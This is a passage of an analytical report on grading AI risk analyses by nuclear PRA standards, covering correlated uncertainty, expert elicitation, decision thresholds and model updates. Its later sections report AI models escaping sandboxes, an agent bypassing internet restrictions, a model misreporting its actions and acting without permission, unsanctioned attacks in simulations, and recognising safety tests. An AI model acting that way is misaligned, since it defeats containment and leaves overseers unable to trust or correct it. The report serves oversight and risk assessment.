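This is the state-of-knowledge correlation from the nuclear standard. In Drouin and colleagues' example, two valves fail with the same uncertain probability, which averages 0.0015. Assuming independence understates the mean chance that both fail by a factor of about 2.7, and the variance by a factor of about 50. The error can lead analysts to drop scenarios they should keep. With a cutoff of 10 in a million, analysts who assume independence would calculate 7 in a million for the two-step attack and drop it from the risk model, even though its true mean is five times the cutoff.

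The correlation is easy to confuse with common-cause failure. In a common-cause failure, two classifiers fail together because they share a weakness. The correlation is between the analysts' estimates for the two classifiers, which can both be too optimistic because they come from the same flawed test. NUREG-1855 warns that accounting for one of these problems does not account for the other.

AI abilities tend to rise together, so analysts who have underestimated one have probably underestimated others too. Ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and experts are unlikely to estimate them all carefully. A simpler option is to add one variable for the AI model's general ability and link it to each of the ten parameters. This could overstate the correlations, because an AI model may improve at coding without getting better at explaining laboratory work. Analysts can check how much correlation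 affects the result by calculating it twice, first with the parameters independent and then with them fully correlated.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by taking all the inputs for each simulation run from one expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 40% each. If each run uses one expert, the average chance of completing both steps is (0.01 + 0.16) / 2 = 8.5%. Averaging the experts first gives 25% for each step and 6.25% for both. However, their method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they expect better odds to attract more attackers.

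Under the NRC guidance, if the state-of-knowledge correlation is important in the sequences that matter most, even an analyst working at Category I has to meet the Category II requirements for that calculation. An AI standard could use the same rule.

### Expert elicitation

Many inputs to AI risk models come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people with relevant knowledge. The procedure adds uncertainty because different experts or questions would have produced different estimates.

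SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and revise them privately, and researchers then combine the results. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for all four is supposed to reduce overconfidence. One expert's range may carry 70% confidence and another's 90%, so analysts have to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them.

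Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a well-calibrated expert gives twenty ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 12 do, the expert's ranges are too narrow. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises and have skilled forecasters question their reasoning. Both steps are sensible, but good calibration on questions with known answers may not carry over to AI-assisted crime, where there are few outcomes to check estimates against.

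The raw estimates from the pilot study by Murray and colleagues show how much the discussion itself can matter. For the fourth hacking task, where the two groups ended up far apart, the average estimates were:

| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 51.7% | 33.5% | 18 points |
| After discussion | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25 points |

One member of the first group began at 40%, fairly close to the second group, and moved to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. An example with only five people proves little, but it suggests that agreement within a group is weak evidence that the group is right. The average of all five final estimates is 48%, and nobody's final estimate was between 33% and 55%. A standard should require analysts who report an average to also show the individual estimates from before and after the discussion.

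Discussion can also correct mistakes. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%, perhaps because the group had cleared up a misreading. Other problems came from the design. Participants asked how strong the victim's defenses were, and whether the AI model could solve a task once or consistently. On the second question, SaferAI's later method defines solving a task as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Some participants also felt drawn toward higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A random order might help with this.

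### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI uses simulated experts because eliciting estimates from human experts is slow. One of the five profiles is a "red team operator" who simulates attacks on large companies and focuses on what works in practice. The language model first analyzes the benchmark task, then sets a plausible range, checks itself for over- and underconfidence, and gives an estimate with reasons.

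Murray and colleagues report several test results that support this approach. The simulated experts could tell hard hacking tasks from easy ones and gave higher uplift estimates for AI models that could solve harder tasks. Their estimates also changed coherently when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the victim's defenses. Uplift estimates based on two benchmarks of similar abilities were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

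These tests mostly measure consistency, though, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. In the pilot, the simulated experts closely matched one of the two human groups but disagreed with the other. In the later ransomware study, their estimates of the total increase in risk differed from those of human experts by a factor of more than ten. All of this evidence comes from the team that developed the method.

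Five profiles of one language model are unlikely to provide five independent opinions either. If n estimates all have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of independent estimates would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a made-up correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Simulated experts look useful for deciding which inputs deserve human attention. I wouldn't use them for a number that could change a release decision, and a developer certainly shouldn't use the AI model under assessment to estimate its own risk.

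### When one modeling choice dominates

METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large model uncertainty can be. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not consider the results robust.

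Testing the model on more tasks would narrow the statistical range around each figure but would not show which figure to use, because that depends on the question. For an estimate of uplift, a run in which the model fools the scoring software is poor evidence that it could do the real task. But if the model got its result by breaking into another system, the run may be good evidence of hacking ability. An analyst who needs a time horizon as an input should try all three figures in the risk model and check whether the decision changes.

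In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change an assumption and recalculate the result. Suppose a regulator caps the additional damage from AI at $10 million a year, and the central estimate is $8 million. The table shows what happens if the chance of taking over an account and the number of attempts are each 10% higher.

| Account takeover | Attempts per year | Added damage | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
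| 30% | 600 | $8.0 million | Yes |
| 33% | 600 | $9.8 million | Yes |
| 30% | 660 | $9.8 million | Yes |
| 33% | 660 | $11.8 million | **No** |

Changing one assumption at a time would miss the problem, so Drouin and colleagues treat combinations of assumptions as a separate case. Analysts can also work backwards from the limit. With 600 attempts, added damage reaches the $10 million limit when the chance of taking over an account is 33.3%, so analysts only have to judge whether the true chance could be that high, rather than estimate its full distribution.

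An ensemble is a set of different risk models for the same question. Analysts can give each model a weight and combine the results. NUREG-1855 allows this but notes that it is unusual in nuclear work, with exceptions such as a 1990 NRC risk study and earthquake hazard evaluations. Analysts choose the weights by judgment, and the average can hide disagreement between the models. For example, equal weights on METR's three figures would give a time horizon of at least 117 hours, which none of the scoring rules produced.

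Ensembles are more informative when analysts report each model's result separately and the models have different weaknesses. A scenario model and a Bayesian network that use the same five experts' estimates will share those experts' errors. Jackson and colleagues list the use of multiple models as an open question in AI risk modeling, so a standard should probably require a second model only for the most important decisions.

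### Labeling the result

A reader needs to know whether a figure is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. The word "conservative" doesn't make this clear, because it is used in different ways. In NUREG-1855, a conservative estimate overstates the risk. The pilot study describes the lower of its two groups' estimates as a "conservative lower bound", meaning roughly the least uplift to expect. A regulator who confused the two meanings could mistake the minimum risk for the maximum.

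An upper bound calculated from several uncertain inputs needs a statement about how those inputs depend on each other. Suppose an analyst multiplies three lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the median result. This is the correct 95th percentile if the inputs are fully correlated, but if they are independent, the correct figure is only about 54 times the median.

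Even a correct 95th percentile from a simulation is not an upper bound on the risk if it covers only parameter uncertainty, because it leaves out scenarios missing from the model and other ways the model could be structured. It may also describe only the average year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges reflect uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of outcomes, and so probably understate total risk when rare attacks do much of the damage. They recommend modeling such extremes separately. If one successful extortion in 1,000 did $1 billion of damage, those rare cases alone would add $1 million to the average damage per success.

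### An illustrative set of requirements

These requirements are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. Each category includes the requirements of the previous one.

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Give a range and the reasons for it | Give distributions for the inputs that matter most, and calculate the mean result | Give distributions for all inputs, and model extreme outcomes separately |
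| Shared uncertainty | Calculate the result with related inputs independent and then fully shared. **If the decision changes, meet Category II** | In each simulation run, use one value for inputs that rest on the same evidence or ability | Estimate partial correlations and show how they affect the result |
| Model uncertainty | List the main assumptions and the direction in which each could be wrong | Test credible alternatives, alone and in combination, and identify those that change the decision | Build a second risk model with a different structure, and report both results |
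| Completeness uncertainty | List known gaps | Show with a bounding or conservative estimate that each gap is too small to change the decision | Have an outside team look for more gaps, and justify a margin for unknown ones |
| Expert elicitation | Name the experts' fields and give the exact questions | Use private estimates before and after discussion, and publish them individually without names | Use at least two separate groups, and test calibration on related questions with known answers |
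| Simulated experts | Label their estimates, and have a human expert check them | Compare them with human estimates on a sample that includes quantities | Use human estimates for any input that could change the decision |
| Label | State whether the result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound | State whether a central estimate is a mean, a median or a most likely value, and which kinds of uncertainty the range covers | Have reviewers confirm that the label still fits after the tests of structure and gaps |

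## Matching rigor to decisions

The draft requirements describe what an analysis contains at each grade, but not which grade a developer needs. Nuclear plant owners choose the grade based on the change they want the regulator to approve. AI developers could do the same, except that they must make some decisions before the AI model exists.

### Six decisions

Before a **training run** starts, analysts have only capability forecasts, results from earlier models and tests of the computing environment. Caputo and colleagues recommend assigning a risk tier even then, based on estimated capabilities, and reassessing it until after deployment. During the run, analysts can also test intermediate versions. The developer can stop the run and return to an earlier version, but can't undo a break-in at another company. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it relies mainly on sandboxes (isolated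 computing environments) and monitoring at this stage, because it is less certain of the model's alignment. The chance that containment fails therefore matters most.

For **internal use**, the developer has test results but no record of the model doing practical work. The developer can switch the model off, though employees may have given it access to the company's code and systems. The model's propensity to act harmfully matters more here than the uplift it could give someone trying to cause harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

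For a **limited release**, the developer also has records of internal use, and it can choose its customers and cut them off. Much of the argument then depends on account checks, since a criminal with a stolen account gets the same model.

By the time of a **general release**, the developer may also have outside tests and data from the limited release. It can withdraw the model, but attackers keep any help they have already received. The developer can't vet every user, so the decision depends mostly on the estimated failure rate of the safeguards.

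Before releasing a model's weights, a developer may have months of data from a hosted version, but those data describe the model with its safeguards on. The release decision has to rely almost entirely on the risk estimate, because nobody can recall the copies if the estimate is later corrected.

**Removing a safeguard** is the decision with the best evidence because the developer has logs of what the safeguard blocked, although they omit criminals it deterred from trying. In the extortion example, removing one of two partly dependent layers increases damage by about $590,000 a year, from about $210,000 to $800,000. The developer can usually restore the layer quickly.

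### A rule for choosing the grade

More rigor is worth paying for if it might change the decision and a wrong decision would be costly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a better analysis would show a planned release to be unacceptable, and that canceling it would avoid $5 million of expected damage. The analysis is then worth up to $1 million. If the chance is only 1%, it is worth $50,000. (These numbers are invented.)

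The chance that the analysis changes the decision depends on how close the estimate is to the risk threshold and how much the decision relies on the estimate instead of other evidence. The cost of a wrong decision depends on how severe the harm is and how long the developer would take to reverse it. If a hosted model unexpectedly adds $8 million of damage a year and the developer withdraws it after three months, the mistake costs $2 million. If the developer has published the weights, the same mistake costs $40 million over five years, unless someone else would soon have published an equally capable model.

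These four factors lead to the following rule, which is illustrative:

1. **Make a rough estimate with bounds, at Category I.** If the upper bound is below the threshold, the risk is acceptable. If a lower bound is already above it, the risk is not. In both cases the analysis can stop.
2. **Check whether other evidence decides the matter.** If a model has failed a security test that it must pass before release, nobody needs a better risk estimate to hold it back.
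3. **Otherwise, meet Category II** for every element that could move the estimate across the threshold.
4. **Meet Category III for those elements** if the harm could be severe and the developer couldn't reverse the step in time. "Severe" could mean more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, the level in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The second step could become a loophole. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so outsiders can't tell how much each piece of evidence counted. A standard should require developers to state in advance which evidence they will base the decision on. Developers should also set the grade before they see the results, because they pay for the analysis while other people bear most of the damage.

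### A worked example

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure) for the yearly chance that an AI model contributes to some severe harm.

For one model, analysts calculate a crude upper bound of 2 in 100,000 by assuming that every person with the motive tries, that the model helps all of them and that no safeguard works. The bound is 50 times lower than the threshold, so a more careful analysis would produce a smaller number and lead to the same decision. This reasoning doesn't hold if the number is only a pessimistic total for the scenarios that analysts happened to model, because other scenarios could add to the risk.

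For a second model, the central estimate is 4 in 10,000, well below the threshold, but the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, three times the threshold. If the uncertainty is lognormal, with these figures as the median and the 95th percentile, the mean is about 8.5 in 10,000 and there is a 23% chance that the true risk exceeds the threshold. A regulator would approve the model if the threshold applied to the mean but refuse it if the threshold applied to the 95th percentile.

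The developer of the second model needs at least Category II. If the central estimate stays the same, better evidence has to bring the upper bound down from 7.5 times that estimate to less than 2.5 times. It might be cheaper to change the decision instead. If the developer releases the model to only a tenth of the planned customers and the risk falls in proportion, the upper bound drops to 3 in 10,000 and the rough analysis is enough.

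### Ranking safeguards and enforcing thresholds

A risk model can rank safeguards correctly even if its totals are badly wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same measure best. Suppose one model estimates that three alternative safeguards would leave $1 million, $2 million and $3 million in damage a year, and another estimates $6 million, $12 million and $18 million, respectively. The same safeguard leaves the least damage in both. But if the limit is $5 million a year, all three safeguards pass under the first model and fail under the second.

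Errors cancel out of a ranking only if they affect every option equally. A wrong figure for the number of attackers usually does, but a wrong assumption about how easily attackers can fool one particular classifier could reverse the order. Category I is therefore enough for choosing between safeguards only if analysts test them all in the same way and check that the order stays the same under reasonable changes in the assumptions.

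Even with better inputs, a risk model built for ranking may not be suitable for enforcing a threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the two uses may need different model structures, because ranking depends on the causal pathways through which safeguards work, while enforcing a threshold requires clarity around the boundary. If a model's total is only a lower bound, it can justify refusing a release but not approving one, because the actual risk may be higher.

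Removing a safeguard requires the stricter kind of analysis because the remaining risk must still be below the threshold. Ranking the system's risk with and without the safeguard is not enough to show this.

### How many grades, and what a weak element does

A grade is useful only if some decision requires it. The rule above uses three grades and requires the highest mainly for publishing the weights of a model that could cause severe harm. The nuclear committee dropped its top grade partly because the extra work went into details that hardly affected the result. Under this rule, the extra work would go into the elements that determine the decision, so the case for keeping a top grade is stronger.

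However, some Category III requirements may be impossible to meet. A trial that can detect a 1.4-fold increase in a low success rate needs over 1,600 people in each group. If no developer can run one, requiring it amounts to banning the release. A regulator might want such a ban, but it should do so openly. Two grades would probably be enough for most requirements, with a third for the few that bear on irreversible steps. More grades would mostly lead to more disputes among reviewers about where the boundaries lie.

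Giving the whole risk model the grade of its weakest element has some justification when analysts multiply several quantities. Suppose they know the number of attempts to within a factor of 10, and the uplift and the safeguards' failure rate each to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent and lognormal, they know the product to within a factor of about 12. Knowing the uplift exactly would reduce that factor only to about 11, while knowing the number of attempts to within a factor of 3 would reduce it to 4.4.

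A weak element shouldn't cap the claim when it hardly affects the decision. For example, a rough propensity estimate does no harm to a model of extortion by human criminals, and neither does a rough estimate for a pathway that could add at most 1% of the limit. A standard could apply the cap only when replacing the weak element with a pessimistic value would change the decision. The search for scenarios needs stricter treatment, because analysts can't put a pessimistic value on a pathway they haven't found. If that search is too weak for the decision, high grades elsewhere shouldn't compensate.

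Developers should therefore report a grade for each element and avoid claiming a single grade for the whole risk model.

### Incidents and pauses in training

Several decisions at OpenAI in 2026 can be used to test the rule. The Hugging Face breach in July happened after models OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and reached the internet, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. The rule would have required Category II evidence for the sandbox in a test of highly capable hacking agents, because the safety of outsiders depended on the sandbox and nobody could undo a breach. Since the breach, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its research systems, which is closer to Category II evidence.

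OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. The possibility that Astra was Critical therefore affected training as well as release.

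The pause rested on one incident and a capability finding that OpenAI couldn't rule out. A pause needs little more evidence than that because it is easy to reverse. OpenAI also sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, which has the same effect as acting on an upper bound. Still, OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, and its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

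Resuming an activity requires better evidence than pausing it. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller ones, tested its safeguards and sought "more evidence of alignment". It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. An outsider can check compliance with the 30-minute rule, but "more evidence" doesn't specify how much is needed. Requiring a particular grade of evidence before a run resumes would specify the amount.

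OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The query seems to have done little harm, but it showed that an assumption about containment was wrong. Suppose a developer has claimed that agents escape in one run out of 10,000, and an escape occurs within the first 500 runs (both numbers are invented). If the claim were true, the chance of an escape that early would be about 5%. The developer should remove the risk reduction it attributed to the sandbox and recalculate its risk estimate, even if the escape caused no damage.

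### Safety cases before training continues

At the end of September, OpenAI proposed a more formal basis for these decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

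*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but extending them to training has some precedent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the approval process in OpenAI's guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for weaknesses in it and independently assesses the risk in a written dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.

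The dissent is a good idea, and it resembles nuclear peer review except that its author works for the developer. But neither a dissent nor a veto determines how good the evidence has to be. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases, which organize the argument but aren't meant to estimate probabilities. Capability categories could apply to that evidence. If a safety case depends on the claim that a sandbox will contain the model, the standard would specify the grade of analysis needed to support that claim.

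In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would also give analysts more data for estimating propensity, because attempts are more common than successful escapes.

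### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI described the decision as separate from the September pause. CBS News quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

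This comparison of two models was enough to justify holding the newer one back, though the public accounts include no estimate of harm. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so the decision was easier to reverse than a harmful release would have been. Evidence that the new model behaved no worse than its predecessor would have justified approving it only if the predecessor's own risk was acceptable.

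That condition is doubtful. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) points to the unsanctioned attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in AISI's simulations. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) reports that the model recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it after the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Her account is second-hand, and OpenAI's own evaluations were more favorable. But if she is right, the decision to release the model fails the rule. An unclear result is a reason to require stronger evidence, or to restrict access until that evidence exists.

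Jasper Jackson mainly objects that a company with a financial interest shouldn't make these decisions alone. The same objection applies to choosing a grade, since a developer could describe a harm as less severe, or a step as easier to reverse, to avoid a stricter analysis. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Only a regulator could stop a developer from moving the threshold, though an outside reviewer could confirm the grade.

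### Minimum grades for each decision

The table applies the rule to each decision that a Category I bound hasn't settled. It is illustrative, and no standards body has adopted it. If the bound is clearly below the threshold, Category I is enough for every element, although an outside team should check the bound before a developer publishes weights. For the other decisions that could cause severe harm, step 4 still applies, and the elements that could change the decision move up to Category III if the developer couldn't reverse that decision in time.

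| Decision | Scenarios | Uplift | Propensity | Safeguards | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between safeguards | I | I | I | I, with the same tests for each option | I |
| Start or continue a training run | II | I | I: assume that the model tries to escape | II, for containment and monitoring | I |
| Internal use | II | I | II | II | II |
| Limited release | II | I | II | II, including account checks | II |
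| General release | II | II | II | II | II |
| Release of weights | **III** | **III** | I: assume the worst, since users can retrain the model | I, with no credit, or **III** if data filtering gets credit | **III** |
| Remove a safeguard | II, including pathways that it used to block | II | II if it limits the model's own actions, otherwise I | II, for the layers that remain | II |

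## Keeping the risk model current

A risk model describes an AI system, its safeguards and its attackers as they were when analysts collected the evidence. A risk model that met the right grade at the system's release can fall below it later even if nobody changes the analysis, for instance because a jailbreak spreads or customers connect new tools to the system. A standard therefore has to specify when analysts must redo the analysis and how much of it they must redo.

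### Configuration control at nuclear plants

In nuclear engineering, configuration control means keeping a PRA consistent with the plant. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC gives three reasons why a plant's estimated risk may change: new data on equipment reliability, changes in the plant's design or operation, and better methods of analysis. The owner has to monitor the PRA's inputs, decide when new information calls for an update, and control the versions of the computer codes.

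The owner must also consider the combined effect of changes that haven't yet gone into the model. In the extortion example, the AI model adds $8 million of damage a year and the limit is $10 million. If four small product changes each raise the chance of taking over an administrator's account by one percentage point, each adds only $0.6 million. A developer could dismiss each change as minor, but together they bring the total to $10.4 million.

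Nuclear practice distinguishes PRA maintenance from PRA upgrades. Broadly, maintenance brings the existing model up to date, for example with a new failure rate for a pump, while an upgrade changes the model's methods or scope. In preliminary NRC slides, upgrades include basic changes to the model and revisions to established methods. An upgrade needs a new peer review, but only of what changed.

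The boundary determines whether outsiders check the work. The NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* (2020), written for the agency's advisers on reactor safety, lists among the guide's additions a process for telling the two apart. The staff also replaced the 2009 standard's definitions of both terms with new ones, according to Sandia National Laboratories' list of the staff's comments.

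Peer reviewers examine both the PRA and the owner's procedures for updating it. Their review stays current only if it covers later changes to the PRA and to the standard. An NRC inspection procedure also recommends that government inspectors look at the configuration control program for some of the cases they sample each year.

Federal regulations set maximum intervals. The four-year upgrade applies only to holders of combined licenses, according to *Maintenance of records, making of reports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Under a separate NRC rule, owners who use a PRA to sort equipment by safety significance must review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refueling outages, usually every three or four years, and update the PRA as appropriate.

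The plant's main safety report has a shorter cycle. Revisions can be at most 24 months apart, and each may leave out changes from the six months before filing, so an owner can comply with a report that is 30 months behind the plant. The eCFR text also requires a company officer to certify that the revision presents the changes accurately, or that there were none. An AI standard could easily require the same certification. Without it, a regulator can't distinguish a developer that checked and found no changes from one that never checked.

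These intervals may not last. The NRC (2026) proposed in July to update its requirements for almost every stage of a plant's life.

### The pace of change in AI

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks progress in AI, counts 17 changes of the leading model from February 2024 to June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that pace, a four-year interval would span about 30 leading models, and a six-month interval nearly four.

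The count overstates how often any one developer has to start again, since many changes of leader come from a competitor's release and some new leaders are only slightly better. A competitor's release can still affect a developer's risk model, because it changes what attackers would otherwise use. In the extortion example, the new model's added damage is half as large if criminals already have an older model.

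Much of the evidence also takes longer to collect than a leading model typically stays in the lead. The laboratory trial of novices ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that both risk modeling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up. Repeating the whole analysis more often would worsen this shortage, so a standard has to reduce the work in each update.

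### Events and dates

The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger updates and that fixed dates alone are not enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest four triggers: the release of a significantly more capable model, a report of a new kind of attack campaign, the results of a new capability evaluation, and the failure of a core assumption. Analysts who rely only on fixed dates update too rarely when things change quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

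Triggers can miss gradual changes. Suppose the extortion model is based on 600 attempts a year, or 150 a quarter, and the developer sets a trigger at more than 180 in a quarter. If attempts are independent and victims report all of them, a false alarm will occur in fewer than 1% of quarters. If attempts double, the trigger will go off almost immediately. But if they rise by only 10%, it will go off in about 11% of quarters, even though the added damage has already risen from $8 million to $9.8 million a year. Lowering the trigger to 165 would catch the rise in about half of quarters, but would also cause false alarms in about 10% of quarters when attempts haven't risen.

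A standard should therefore require both. Triggers deal with sudden changes, and a scheduled review picks up the slow ones.

### A register of assumptions

A trigger is only useful if analysts know which parts of the risk model it affects. Jackson and colleagues describe a system that records the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and the analysts' confidence. Whoever maintains the model can then see which assumptions new information may have invalidated.

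The EU Code's rule on conditions that would undermine a release applies to the justification as a whole. A register would extend the rule to individual inputs. The entries below are examples with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Evidence | What would void it | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted criminals inside a network take over an administrator's account 30% of the time | Expert estimates based on hacking benchmarks | The AI system, with any tool that customers can use, solves a harder task than the experts assumed | Evaluation team |
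| Criminals make 600 attempts a year | Incident data and expert estimates | More than 180 attempts in a quarter | Threat intelligence team |
| Both safeguard layers fail together 2.6% of the time | Attacks on the complete stack | A joint failure rate above 4% in a monthly test, or a public jailbreak that works on both | Safeguards team |
| Criminals would otherwise use an older AI model | Records of the models that criminals use | Release of an open model as capable as the developer's own | Evaluation team |

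A large risk model could have hundreds of entries, too many to watch closely. Sensitivity analysis helps analysts decide which ones need the most attention. If the result barely changes when they vary an input widely, an annual check of that input is probably enough.

Getting access to the information is harder. Developers hold the logs of how people use their systems, while police, insurers and security companies may know more about the attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that monitoring depends on who can see each source and who has the mandate to act on it. A standard can't grant anyone access, but it can require analysts to mark an assumption as unmonitored if no one could tell that it had failed.

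### Replacing only the parts that change

The extortion model has ten main inputs. Five describe the world without the AI system: the number of attempts, the chance of success at each of three steps, and the damage per success. The other five depend on the system: the number of attempts with AI, the chance of success at each step with AI, and the failure rate of the safeguards. If analysts keep the two groups separate, they need new values for only the second group when they assess a new AI model.

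Suppose a new model raises the chance of taking over an account from 30% to 36% and changes nothing else. Attackers then succeed 10.8 times a year instead of 9, and the added damage rises from $8 million to $11.6 million. The calculation takes minutes, though obtaining the 36% estimate takes much longer.

The inputs that don't depend on the AI system also drift. Jackson and colleagues observe that methods of attack and defense change from month to month. These inputs need their own review dates, which can be further apart.

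For an AI risk model, updating values without changing the model's structure counts as maintenance. Adding a scenario, adding a route that skips a step, or changing how test scores are converted into probabilities is an upgrade and should get an outside review. A developer whose scenarios included only human attackers would have needed an upgrade after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, because no change in the values could represent an attack that an AI system starts by itself.

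Developers would have an incentive to label upgrades as maintenance. A standard could limit this by counting a change as an upgrade if it adds or removes a scenario, step or dependence, or replaces the method behind a number that could alter the decision. Reviewing only the changed part would keep costs down, as it does for nuclear plants.

### Reusing an earlier analysis

Developers already carry some results over from one model to another, as OpenAI does from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The EU Code reduces duties for models that are no riskier than a reference model.

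Some parts of the risk model are more reusable than others. Scenarios, baselines and damage estimates mostly carry over to a new AI model. Uplift estimates carry over if the new model performs about the same with the same tools. Safeguard estimates are only partly reusable, because two products can share a classifier but differ in how easily users get past the AI model's own refusals. Propensity estimates are the least reusable. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, so reusing the older model's estimate would probably have understated its propensity.

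The standard should also limit chains of reuse. If analysts reuse model A's analysis for model B, and then reuse B's for model C, small differences can add up until C has little in common with A, the model they studied. Each reused result should keep its original date and refer directly to the model it first came from.

Different developers could also share parts of their risk models. Jackson and colleagues suggest common lists of attackers' steps and reusable sections of causal networks, which would save work and make results easier to compare. But an error in a shared part would affect every risk model that used it, so someone would have to maintain the shared parts and notify users of corrections. Peer review could catch some of these errors. The NRC expects nuclear peer reviewers to compare a plant's results with those for similar plants, and reviewers of an AI risk model could similarly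 ask why two comparable systems have very different estimates, or unexpectedly identical ones.

### Margins between revisions

Even a prompt update will be somewhat out of date by the time of the next one, so developers need a safety margin, and a standard could supply the formula that the EU Code lacks. If analysts expect the added damage to double every d months, and the evidence will be t months old just before the next revision, the estimate stays under the limit until then only if:

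estimate today ≤ limit / 2^(t/d)

Suppose the limit is $10 million a year and the doubling time is 12 months (an invented figure). If the evidence will be six months old, the highest acceptable estimate is $7.1 million, so the extortion model's estimate of $8 million is too high. If the evidence will be three months old, the highest acceptable estimate is $8.4 million, so the model's estimate is acceptable.

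The value of t must include the time the analysis takes. If analysts update every three months but need two months to process the evidence, t is five months, the maximum is $7.5 million and the estimate fails again. Developers can therefore choose between updating faster and accepting a stricter limit. They would have to justify the doubling time separately, because a benchmark trend doesn't convert directly into damage.

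### Changes without a new model

A system's risk can change a great deal while its AI model stays the same. In ten of AISI's simulated scenarios, adding one line about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Deleting such a line from a product's instructions could affect the product's risk more than many model releases do.

New tools have similar effects. A model that could only write text becomes more dangerous if customers let it run code on a live network, and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through long tasks) can help it finish attacks it would previously have abandoned. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may remove refusals. The nuclear rules treat changes in operating procedures the same way as changes in equipment, and an AI standard should likewise cover changes to instructions, tools, access and safeguards as well as to the model.

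Records of these settings can be wrong, as when misconfigured cyber evaluations gave Anthropic's models internet access. Nuclear analysts walk through the plant because, as the NRC notes, some information is only available through direct observation. The AI equivalent is to test the live system, for example to confirm that it can't reach the internet. Developers can't inspect every customer's setup, so where they can't, they should assume the most capable combination of tools the service permits.

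### What current rules require

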